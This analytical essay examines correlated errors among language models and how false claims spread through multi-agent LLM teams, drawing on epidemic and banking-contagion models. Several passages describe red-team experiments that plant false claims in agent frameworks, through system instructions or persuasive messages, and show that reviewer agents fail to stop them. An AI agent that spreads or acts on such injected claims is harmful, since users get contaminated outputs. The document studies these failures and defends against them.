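Language models share much more than Knight and Leveson's students did. They learn from overlapping text, and many agents run on the same model. Reid and colleagues call the resulting failures monoculture collapse.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities that nobody would know exactly. Different models' average answers to a question were wrong in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.83 between two models' average errors (about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme questions). Switching to another model therefore removed much less of the error than it would have if the models' errors were independent.

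Multiple-choice tests show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One reason may be that good models miss mainly the questions with a tempting wrong answer. More accurate models will therefore not necessarily be better at correcting one another's errors in a vote.

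Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this is about 2.2, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. When they all agreed, they were right 91% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appears.

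Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and chose many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Forecasts can be checked against the actual outcome. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so part of the correlation comes from the events rather than the models. The human figures also come from other research.

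Correlations between pairs of models also cannot show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. These rates would be the same whether all three were wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all models fail on the same question. When every model is wrong, neither a vote nor a program that picks one model's answer can produce the right one. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted about 2.1%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a few of those may have had a faulty answer key, which would also make every model look wrong.

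### Does mixing models help?

If sharing a model causes agents to make the same errors, using different models should help. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that voting would bring if failures were independent, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions.

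The single-model groups were still more reliable overall, solving 94% of problems compared with 91% for the diverse groups. This is probably because Nogueira and colleagues first discarded programs that failed basic tests, which left more groups from the strong models. A strong group with little diversity can therefore outperform a diverse group with weaker members.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this trade-off when one model checks another. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept a false claim with probability

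*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one model checks another's work, each errs 10% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 4.2% of false claims get past both. A checker from another company might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce that rate to 3.3% if the new checker is equally accurate. But if it errs 15% of the time, the rate is 4.3%, slightly higher than with the original checker.

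The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues' measurements of 15 models. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activations. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of classifier, mixing families made the result slightly worse. On this evidence, a checker's accuracy matters at least as much as which company made it.

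Weak members can reduce the accuracy of large panels even more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that shared a misconception outvoted the correct answer on some of them. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

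Diversity does help when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Chen found that a mixed group beat repeated answers from one model when the answers were of similar quality. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose such groups without graded answers. They collected 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the replies of each pair of models compressed together, since texts that share many patterns fit into a smaller file. Pairs whose replies shared fewer patterns also gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, and groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Choosing models whose replies differed in *meaning* did not have this effect. The benchmarks had short, fixed answers, so it is still unknown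 whether the method works for agents that use tools over many steps.

To find out in advance how much a mixed team could gain, developers can give all the candidate models the same graded tasks and compare the best model's score with the share of tasks that at least one model gets right. In one of Chen's tests, with 15 models, these figures were 92.3% and 96.7%, so a perfect choice among the answers would have added 4.4 points. Chen tried four programs that chose a model for each question, and the best gained about half a point. The questions gave little indication of which model would be right, so gaining the rest of those points requires checking the answers.

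## Feedback loops and the threshold at which errors grow

Agents that share no weakness can still end up with the same error if one makes it and the others read it. Yu and colleagues' REPA method follows an error for only a fixed number of steps, so it cannot show whether the error would keep spreading if the agents kept exchanging messages. That depends on whether agents adopt the error faster than they drop it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, used the mathematics of epidemics to express this condition as a formula. They then planted false claims in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents.

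### A model of adoption and correction

The model follows one false claim through a team that works in rounds. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Two probabilities describe each round:

- *β*, the adoption probability, is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from one teammate who holds it and whose output the agent reads.
- *δ*, the correction rate, is the chance that an agent drops the claim, whether because it checked a source, noticed a contradiction or simply stopped using the claim.

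A matrix *A* records the topology. Its entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output and 0 if it does not.

Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in the current round. Agent *i* adopts the claim from a teammate *j* only if *j* holds it and passes it on successfully, which has probability *βs*ⱼ. The chance that this does not happen is 1 − *βs*ⱼ. If the teammates' influences are independent, we can multiply these chances to find the probability that nobody passes the claim on. The probability that at least one teammate does is therefore

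*f*ᵢ = 1 − ∏ (1 − *βs*ⱼ), multiplied over every *j* that *i* reads.

With *β* = 0.2 and two teammates who certainly hold the claim, this is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

An agent can hold the claim in the next round either because it already held it and did not drop it, or because it has just adopted it. This gives the update rule

new *s*ᵢ = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)*f*ᵢ.

To find out whether a rare claim spreads, suppose that every *s* is close to zero. Then 1 − *s*ᵢ is close to 1, and we can ignore products of two small probabilities. What remains is

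new *s*ᵢ ≈ (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ + *β* × (the sum of *s*ⱼ over the teammates that *i* reads),

or, for all agents at once,

new *s* ≈ ((1 − *δ*)*I* + *βA*)*s*,

where *I* is the identity matrix.

Some patterns of probabilities keep their shape when we apply *A*, because *A* multiplies every entry by the same factor. Such a factor is an eigenvalue of *A*, and the largest one in absolute value is the spectral radius, *ρ*(*A*). Each round multiplies the pattern that belongs to it by 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*). A rare claim grows if this number is above one, which means that

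*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

### Four ways to connect four agents

Suppose four agents have an adoption probability of 0.2 and a correction rate of 0.3. We can find the spectral radius by giving each agent a number and replacing that number with the sum of the numbers of the agents that agent reads.

In a full mesh, every agent reads three others. If all of them start with 1, they all get 3, so the spectral radius *ρ* is 3. In a one-way ring, each agent reads one other, so the numbers stay at 1 and *ρ* = 1. In a two-way star, the hub reads three leaves and each leaf reads only the hub. If the hub starts with √3 and the leaves with 1, the hub gets 3 and the leaves get √3. Every number grows by a factor of √3, so *ρ* is about 1.73. In a one-way chain, the first agent reads no other agent and gets 0, the second gets 0 a round later, and after four rounds all the numbers are 0, so *ρ* = 0.

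| Topology | *ρ* | *βρ* (threshold 0.3) | Long-run growth factor per round | A rare claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | dies out |
| One-way ring | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | dies out |
| Two-way star | 1.73 | 0.35 | 1.05 | grows slowly |
| Full mesh | 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | grows |

The ring contains a feedback loop, but the claim dies out because agents drop it faster than the loop returns it. An agent keeps the claim for 1/0.3, or about 3.3, rounds on average and has a 20% chance per round of convincing its one reader, so it causes at most 0.67 further adoptions. The general formula for this number is *βρ*/*δ*, which gives about 1.15 for the star and 2 for the mesh. The number plays the same role as *g* in the earlier example of failures that trigger more failures.

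Above the threshold, the claim's spread levels off before every agent holds it, because fewer agents are left to adopt it. The full update rule settles where adoption and correction balance. In the mesh, each agent then holds the claim with a probability of about 45%. In the star, which is only just above the threshold, the probability is about 16% for the hub and 9% for each leaf.

The update rule also describes averages, and chance can make a small team's outcome differ from them. In the mesh, there is a 24% chance that the first agent drops the claim before anyone else adopts it. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) simulated a similar process with 32 agents in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, as part of a model that also requires a minimum reliability. When each adoption led to 1.2 more on average, the claim reached seven or more agents in only about 20% of runs. At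 0.64, well below the threshold, it still did so in about 5%.

A chain can never pass the threshold, but it can still carry an error to its end, which is called error carry-through. With the probabilities in the example, the fourth agent adopts the first agent's claim at some point in about 12% of runs. If agents adopted the claim 90% of the time and never dropped it, nearly every run would end with a wrong result. The threshold shows whether a team can sustain an error by sending it back, not whether the error reaches the final output.

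### What the fitted numbers look like

To test the model, Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to one agent in a team of five and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They did this 20 times per topology and chose the *β* and *δ* that fitted best. The spectral radii and products in this table follow from the topologies they used.

| Topology (five agents) | Fitted *β* | Fitted *δ* | *ρ* | *βρ* | Agents with the codeword at the end |
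|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

The fitted curves were typically within a few percentage points of the observed ones. This is weaker support for the model than it appears, because each curve had two adjustable numbers and only four data points to match. A codeword also has no meaning, so the test measures whether agents repeat text, not whether they accept a claim. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of real false claims, the typical error was about 17 percentage points.

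The agents almost never dropped the codeword, so *δ* was at or near zero. At that level practically any feedback loop passes the threshold, and the threshold does not separate dangerous loops from harmless ones. The chain has no loop and is below the threshold, yet the codeword reached 92% of its agents. Having a loop therefore made little difference over five rounds. It would matter more in a team that ran for longer and sometimes corrected itself.

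The fitted adoption probability also fell as the number of connections rose. The mesh has twice the star's spectral radius, but its *β* is a little over half the star's, so the products are nearly equal. Perhaps a message has less influence on an agent that reads three others in the same round. If so, the four-agent example, which keeps *β* at 0.2 throughout, exaggerates the difference between a star and a mesh. Niu and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where every sender has a fixed total influence and divides it among its readers, the threshold is the same for every topology.

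Other evidence also suggests that the spectral radius alone does not rank topologies correctly. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), unsupported claims spread least in rings, as the model predicts. But they spread more in networks with a few heavily connected hubs than in full meshes, even though full meshes have the largest spectral radius possible for a network of a given size.

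### When one voice is not enough

In the formula for *f*ᵢ, each teammate makes a separate attempt to convince the reader. With *β* = 0.2, a single teammate succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 89% of the time. Each additional teammate raises the probability by less than the one before.

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told a small model how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured the probability that the model would accept it too. The probability followed an S-shaped curve. A few endorsements had little effect, then acceptance rose steeply, and further endorsements added little. Mistral-7B reached a 50% chance of acceptance at about two peers for a plausible temperature, five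 for a borderline one and ten for an implausible one.

If agents behave like this, the number that start with the error matters as much as the threshold. One agent with an error would convince almost no others, even in a mesh where *βρ*(*A*) appears large, but four or five agents with the same error might convince all the rest. Common-cause failures would then do extra damage, because a shared blind spot gives several agents the same error at the start. In simulations with 30 agents, Banerjee and Moghaddas found that for some claims, identical conditions sometimes led to nearly full adoption and sometimes to very little.

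In networks with the same average number of connections, the claim reached an average of 67% of agents when an agent's neighbours were mostly connected to each other, compared with 43% when the connections were nearly random. Tight groups provide the repeated endorsements that a claim needs to spread when the curve is S-shaped. The spectral radius would not predict this difference, because it is no larger in the tightly grouped network.

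The prompt probably explains part of the S-shape. It described the agent as someone who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, which is close to an instruction to have a tipping point. Agents described as credulous accepted claims after a single endorsement, and those described as sceptical never did. The models were also far smaller than those in most deployed agents. The results therefore show that the independent-attempts formula can fail, but not which curve real teams follow.

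### A false claim in six frameworks

To see how far an error would spread in realistic teams, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved. They tested six frameworks with three or four agents each. LangChain and MetaGPT arranged the agents in chains, LangGraph and CrewAI in stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL in meshes. By the end of every run, all the agents had adopted the claim in every framework except LangChain, where an average of 89% had. The claim moved down the chains one agent at a time, reached all the workers in the stars once the hub had it, and reached every agent in the meshes within three steps. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not stop the claim.

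These rates are alarming, but they depend on where the claim came from. Xie and colleagues put it in the first agent's system instructions, the text in which a developer tells an agent what to do. Models learn in training to give such text high priority, so the first agent had good reason to believe the claim. The later agents received it through the team's ordinary work, and their adoption of it is evidence that a claim can pass from one agent to the next. But a reviewer who sees only the team's own documents may be unable to discover that a notice about a data source is out of date.

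In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead. They tested all six frameworks on three kinds of task (data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge), with 60 runs for each combination. A plain version of the claim reached the final output in at most 12% of runs for every combination except MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did so in 47%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier 89% to 100%, because the tasks were different and this experiment counted contaminated final outputs rather than contaminated agents. But the gap is so large that the source of the claim must explain much of it.

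When the researchers made the claim more persuasive, it reached the final output in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. The topologies were unchanged, so the wording alone took most teams from almost never passing on the claim to passing it on in most runs. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star topology, but CrewAI was far more resistant. In the model's terms, *β* varied much more than *ρ*(*A*), and a developer who knows only the topology knows little about the risk.

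None of these experiments used an error that an agent had made by itself. The plain messages probably come closest, since an agent's own mistake usually comes without added persuasion. But an agent may explain its mistake well and build the rest of its work on it, which would make the mistake more convincing than an isolated false sentence.

### Errors at the hub and errors at the edge

In the two star frameworks, Xie and colleagues compared a claim planted at the hub with the same claim planted at a leaf. From the hub, it reached every agent in both frameworks. From a leaf, the adoption rate was 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. (One leaf is already 25% of a four-agent team. Either the leaf itself often dropped the claim, or the count leaves it out.)

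The model predicts a difference in this direction, but a much smaller one. In a four-agent star, a claim that starts at the hub contributes √3, or about 1.73, times as much to the growing pattern as one that starts at a leaf. The observed ratios were about 6 and 10. One likely reason is that the model uses the same *β* for influence from manager to worker and from worker to manager, while influence in these teams is unequal. Workers follow a manager's instructions, but a manager can ignore one worker's odd remark or never pass it on.

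A hub can therefore protect a team from the other agents' errors but not from the hub's own. If a developer can check only one agent's output in a star, these results are a reason to check the hub's.

### Correcting an error late

Once an error has spread, agents also build further work on it. If an architect agent designs a program around the wrong data source, the engineer writes code for that source and the tester tests the code against it. Xie and colleagues corrected a false claim at different points in such a workflow. On average, 1.0 rounds of work had been contaminated before a correction at step 2, 2.9 before one at step 4, and 3.9 before one at step 6.

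They interpret this as growing resistance to correction, but the measure counts only the contaminated work the team produced before the correction. It would rise over time even if late corrections succeeded as easily as early ones. It does show that a late correction leaves more work to redo.

Banerjee and Moghaddas provide more direct evidence of resistance. They asked agents that already held a claim whether they would keep it, given how many peers agreed. In a simulated population, they then added permanent believers, which never gave up the claim, until everyone had adopted it. When they gradually removed the permanent believers, adoption stayed at 100%, even after none remained. The difference between the pressure needed to establish a claim and the pressure needed to maintain it was greatest for implausible claims.

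This means that *δ* is not constant, although the model of Xie and colleagues assumes it is. Agents drop a claim less often when their neighbours hold it, so a team that could easily have rejected an error at the start may be unable to do so later. This fits the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, in which cascades rarely corrected themselves. But the simulated agents could not look up the temperature and, unlike agents in a debate, exchanged no reasons. Access to outside evidence might restore a high correction rate at any stage.

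### Tracking every claim

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues also built a program that screens messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the evidence and a request to rewrite the message. For claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts, the developer chooses whether the program labels them all as uncertain, verifies only those from influential agents such as managers and summarizers, or verifies every one.

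The researchers tested this in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph with plain and persuasive false claims. For comparison, they had agents review their own messages before sending them.

| Protection | Final outputs without the false claim | Usable outputs without the false claim | Tokens per successful run | Seconds per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
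| Tracking, uncertain claims labelled | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Tracking, influential agents verified | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Tracking, everything uncertain verified | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

Self-review worked fairly well against plain claims but almost never against persuasive ones. The lightest form of tracking provided most of the benefit and used about 1.7 times as many tokens as self-review. Verifying everything used 4.5 times as many and improved the result by only a few more points. Results varied by framework, and the lightest policy kept one kind of persuasive claim out of only 58% of LangGraph's outputs.

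Usable output needs to be reported separately, because a defence can stop an error by stopping the work. An existing defence that checked whole messages for safety kept the false claim out of 79% of final outputs, and another that checked which agent could hand work to which kept it out of 76%. But only 11% and 16% of runs, respectively, produced a usable result without the claim.

Detection alone made almost no difference. When Xie and colleagues let the program identify false claims but not block messages or send them back, only 3% of outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2% without any protection. The checking still used about 35,000 tokens per run.

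Verification relied on GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A company whose agents work on new questions would often lack such a knowledge base, so the program might leave many more claims uncertain.

The program did not bring the teams below the growth threshold. In a four-agent LangGraph star, the fitted *β* fell from 0.42 without protection to 0.04 with full verification, and the share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 80% to 4%. But the fitted *δ* also fell, from 0.08 to 0, so *βρ* was still larger than *δ*. At the resulting growth of 7% per round, a rare claim would take about ten rounds to double. The program thus slowed the claim enough for a short task, while a team that runs for weeks would need real correction as well. (The fitted *δ* may be unreliable here, since few agents adopted the claim and there was little to correct.)

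### A system value above one

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) applied the spectral radius to agents that judge each other's work, and reported that weak influences between pairs of agents add up to a cascade. The experiment used three copies of DeepSeek-chat. Each agent had five methods of answering a question, such as working step by step or citing evidence, and a weight for each method that determined how often the agent used it. After another agent picked the better of two answers, the winning method's weight rose by 8% and the losing method's fell by 4%.

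After 20 rounds, Liu measured each agent's influence on each of the others as the change in the weights relative to their original size. The six average values ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Liu put them into a three-by-three matrix and calculated a spectral radius of 1.391. Since this is above one, *Contagion Networks* concludes that preferences would cascade if all three agents judged each other.

Most of the spectral radius of 1.391 comes from the matrix's diagonal, where Liu set each agent's influence on itself to 1. This adds exactly 1 to every eigenvalue, and without it the spectral radius is 0.391. The influences between agents could not produce 1.391 by themselves, because the spectral radius of a matrix without negative entries is never larger than its largest row sum, and the other agents' influences on any one agent add up to at most about 0.45.

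With a diagonal of 1, even a weak feedback loop gives a value above one. Liu acknowledges that this makes the criterion nearly a tautology, and recommends putting zeros on the diagonal and keeping the threshold at one, which Liu says would not change how the teams are classified. But the same team's value would then be 0.391, which is below one, so the recommended test would classify it as not cascading.

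In the growth matrix of Xie and colleagues, (1 − *δ*)*I* + *βA*, the diagonal entries 1 − *δ* are the share of an earlier change that an agent keeps. Setting them to 1 assumes that agents never lose a preference they have picked up, while 0 means they lose all of it at each step. If 0.391 takes the place of *βρ*, preferences would grow only if agents lost less than 39% of a change over the same period. Liu did not measure this loss, so the experiment does not establish whether the team is above or below the threshold. A larger team could pass the threshold even with zeros on the diagonal. For example, if every influence were 0.2 and did not weaken as agents were added, a full mesh would pass it with seven or more agents.

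Some or even all of the 0.391 may also be random drift rather than influence, because the measure records how far an agent's weights moved, whatever the direction. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the weights still moved by an average of 0.13 in one comparison and 0.17 in another, where real judges from three different companies had moved them by only 0.15. The system value with coin flips was about 1.19, so random drift alone produces a "cascade" by this criterion.

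To support the prediction, Liu compared two arrangements of the same agents. In the first, the first agent judged the second, the second judged the third, and the third judged the first. *Contagion Networks* calls this a chain, but it is a one-way ring. The product of its three influences, a loop gain, averaged about 0.013, so almost none of an agent's influence would survive one trip around the ring. In the second arrangement, a full mesh, the diversity of each agent's methods fell by 0.9% to 1.6%, which Liu counts as confirmation of a cascade. But each agent started with its methods weighted equally, the most diverse distribution possible, so any change would have reduced diversity. The mesh result also comes from a single run.

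A small coding test found no clear harm from the preferences that did spread. Three agents from different companies solved 5 of 30 problems before the experiment and 9 of 30 afterwards. A better test of the cascade would measure *δ* directly. It would let one agent's judgements shift another's weights, then switch to neutral feedback and record how much of the shift remained.

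## How much connection is too much

According to the growth threshold, the safest team has few links, because adding a link never lowers the spectral radius and usually raises it. But agents also need links to compare answers and correct each other's mistakes. Economists have studied a similar conflict in banking, where banks that lend to each other share losses but can also cause each other to fail.

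### Small and large losses among five banks

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models a group of banks that owe each other money. Suppose there are five banks, and each earns 12 from its investments, owes 10 to its depositors and 20 to other banks, and is owed 20 by other banks. If everyone pays, each bank has 2 to spare. A bank that cannot pay everything pays its depositors first and divides the rest among the banks it owes.

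In a full mesh, each bank owes 5 to each of the other four. Suppose one bank loses 8 of its 12 in earnings. It has 4 left, collects 20 from the other banks and pays its depositors 10, which leaves 14 to cover a debt of 20. It fails, and each of the other banks receives 3.5 instead of 5. They can cover the missing 1.5 from the 2 they have to spare, so no other bank fails.

In a one-way ring, each bank owes the whole 20 to the next one. The second bank receives 14 instead of 20 and, after adding its spare 2, can pay only 16. The third can pay only 18. The fourth receives 18, adds its spare 2 and pays in full, so three banks fail.

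If the first bank loses 11 instead of 8, all five fail in both networks, because together they have only 10 to spare. In general, the dividing line is a loss of

*n*(*a* − *v*),

where *n* is the number of banks, *a* is what each normally earns and *v* is what each owes its depositors. Acemoglu and colleagues compare networks in which every bank owes and is owed the same total. If these debts are large enough, they prove, the full mesh has the fewest failures below the line and the ring has the most. Above the line, no network is worse than these two, and a network of nearly separate groups does better.

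| Network of five banks | Failures after a loss of 8 | Failures after a loss of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 1 | 5 |
| One-way ring | 3 | 5 |
| Separate groups of two and three | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

Separate groups protect the other banks by leaving more of the loss with depositors. When a bank in the group of two loses 11, its depositors lose 7. In the full mesh they would lose only 1, but the other banks would use up all their spare cash. The full mesh outcome is worse in the model because the 11 is lost whoever bears it, while each failed bank also has to abandon a long-term investment.

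Several moderate losses can do as much damage as one large loss. If *p* banks suffer a loss at the same time, the dividing line for each falls to *n*(*a* − *v*)/*p*. In the mesh, a loss of 8 at one bank causes no other bank to fail, but losses of 6 at each of two banks cause all five to fail. A weakness that several banks share is therefore especially dangerous in a dense network.

Dividing a loss among more banks helps only because each bank can absorb a small loss completely. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in models where firms pass on gains and losses in simple proportion, a ring is as stable as any other network of this kind.

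### When sharing risk strengthens a loop

Battiston, Delli Gatti and colleagues (*Liaisons dangereuses*, 2012) found that sharing risk can also become harmful when no single loss is large. They measured a bank's robustness as the ratio of its own capital to its assets. In their model, this ratio starts at 1 and moves up and down with random gains and losses, and the bank defaults when it reaches 0. If a bank shares its risks with *k* partners whose gains and losses are independent, the ratio's typical fluctuation falls from *σ* to *σ*/√*k*, which by itself always makes default rarer.

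The model then adds a reaction from creditors, who compare the bank's latest change with its usual fluctuation every quarter. If the bank has lost more than usual, they raise its interest rate or demand more collateral, which costs it a fixed amount *α*. This cost hardly stands out if the bank's fluctuations are large, but if they are small, the cost is itself an unusual loss, so the creditors react again the next quarter.

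If creditors react to any drop of more than one standard deviation, the chance that one penalty leads directly to another is

Φ(*α*√*k*/*σ* − 1),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With *σ* = 0.25 and *α* = 0.055, which Battiston and colleagues use in their main example, their formulas give these results:

| Partners | Chance that a penalty leads to another | Chance of default per quarter | Chance of default without penalties |
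|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| 15 | 44% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 88% | 3.2% | 0.06% |

A bank without a recent penalty has a 16% chance of receiving one, whether it has one partner or 100. But only a large enough gain can interrupt a series of penalties, and a bank that shares its risks widely rarely has such gains. Beyond about 15 partners, this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of smaller losses.

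The result depends on the penalty staying the same size. If the penalty shrank as fast as the fluctuations, more partners would always help. Battiston and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are common, for example when each creditor raises the interest rate by a set amount. Something similar could happen in a team of agents if a supervising agent responded to every unusual drop in quality with extra instructions that made the work slightly worse.

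Sharing risk also keeps the banks' levels of robustness closer together, so when one bank defaults, others are probably close to defaulting too.

### Contagion, shared holdings and panic

Extra links between banks do not affect every cause of joint failure in the same way. Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, illustrate contagion with a bank that has investments worth 12 and has lent 10 to other banks. It owes 10 to depositors and 10 to other banks, which leaves 2 of its own capital. If it has lent 2.5 to each of four partners and one of them repays nothing, the loss wipes out its capital and it fails too. If it has lent 1 to each of ten partners, it survives any single default.

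With only one partner, the failure would bring down both banks but go no further. Contagion in this example is therefore worst at an intermediate number of partners, when there are enough links for failures to spread widely and each loan is large enough to make the lender fail. But in the model of Battiston and colleagues, an intermediate number was the safest. Whether moderate connection is best depends on what passes through the links.

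Banks that hold the same assets can fail together even if they have lent each other nothing. This is a common-cause failure, although Jackson and Pernoud class it as indirect contagion, because one bank's forced sales can lower the value of what the others hold. Shared holdings can also undo the benefit of having ten partners. If the second bank's investments fall from 12 to 10 just as the first bank fails, the second bank has no capital left, and an unpaid loan of 1 makes it insolvent.

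A self-fulfilling panic can start without an initial loss. Suppose two banks each owe the other $1 and have no other assets. If both pay, each can cover its debt with the money it receives. If each expects the other not to pay, neither can pay and both fail. Between banks, this kind of failure requires a closed loop of debts, and the banks can prevent it by cancelling those debts against each other. That is harder when the loop runs through many banks and the debts fall due at different times. A team of agents would have a similar loop if two reviewers each approved a draft because the other had.

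### Enough neighbours to vote, few enough to contain an error

Niu and colleagues looked for networks of agents that satisfy two requirements at once. Each agent needs enough neighbours to reach a target accuracy by majority vote, but so few that a false claim does not grow. Their model puts every agent in one of four states:

- Susceptible: the claim does not appear in the agent's current messages, and the agent has no correction.
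- Exposed: the agent has received the claim but has not repeated it.
- Infectious: the agent states the claim, uses it or passes it on as true.
- Corrected: the agent has explicitly rejected the claim and still has the evidence against it.

An exposed agent either adopts the claim or rejects it before repeating it. An infectious agent can drop the claim after a correction, and a susceptible agent can check the claim before anyone sends it to that agent. If a corrected agent loses the evidence, it becomes susceptible again. Researchers can assign all four states from the agents' messages, without guessing what the agents believe.

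Whether the claim grows depends on two quantities and on how many neighbours each agent has. The first quantity, *q*, is the chance that an agent spreads the claim after receiving it. An agent that already has a correction counts as one that will not. The second, *τ*, is the average exposure that one link delivers before the sender stops spreading the claim. If every agent has *k* neighbours, an agent spreading the claim causes an average of *qτk* further adoptions while the claim is still rare. The claim grows if this number is above one, as with *βρ*/*δ* in the model of Xie and colleagues.

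Each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its neighbours. Every answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a coin toss settles ties. The smallest number of neighbours that reaches the target accuracy is *k*\*. With *p* = 65%, a vote among 15 agents is right 88.7% of the time and a vote among 17 is right 90.1% of the time. Adding only a 16th voter doesn't improve accuracy, because it can change the result only by turning a one-vote majority into a tie, and the coin toss is then as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one. A 90% target therefore requires 17 voters, the agent and 16 neighbours, so *k*\* = 16.

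Niu and colleagues prove that no network satisfies both requirements if

*qτk*\* ≥ 1.

The proof is short. In a network with two-way links, the spectral radius is at least as large as the average number of neighbours. If every agent has at least *k*\* neighbours, the average is also at least *k*\*, so the growth number is at least *qτk*\*. If *qτk*\* is below one, a network in which every agent has exactly *k*\* neighbours satisfies both requirements and keeps the growth number as low as possible. (Such a network exists unless *k*\* and the number of agents are both odd.)

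In their example, there are 32 agents and *τ* is 0.12. These are the results for three values of *q* when every agent has the same number of neighbours:

| *q* | Neighbours needed for the vote | Neighbours allowed by the threshold | Suitable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | at least 16 | up to 31 (everyone) | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | at least 16 | up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | at least 16 | up to 12 | none |

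The case with no solution in the table would have one if either the accuracy target or the agents changed slightly. If the developer accepts an accuracy of 87% instead of 90%, 12 neighbours are enough and the growth number is 0.96. If each agent is right 70% of the time instead of 65%, any number of neighbours from 8 to 12 works for the original target. A small improvement in the agents can therefore matter more than the choice of network.

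Even when no network is suitable, a false claim does not always spread widely. In simulations with *q* = 2/3, it reached seven or more agents in about 27% of runs when each agent had 16 neighbours, and in 58% when each had 30.

### Correlated answers leave less room

Niu and colleagues assume that the agents' answers are independent, which real agents' answers rarely are. A simple extension of their example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in a share *c* of cases, all the agents give the same answer, which is right 65% of the time. In all other cases they answer independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then also *c*. If *B* is the accuracy of an independent vote, the accuracy becomes

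0.65*c* + (1 − *c*)*B*.

| Correlation | Neighbours needed for 90% accuracy | Suitable numbers when *q* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 to 24 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 to 24 |
| 0.10 | 22 | 22 to 24 |
| 0.15 | 26 | none |
| 0.20 | more than 31 | none |

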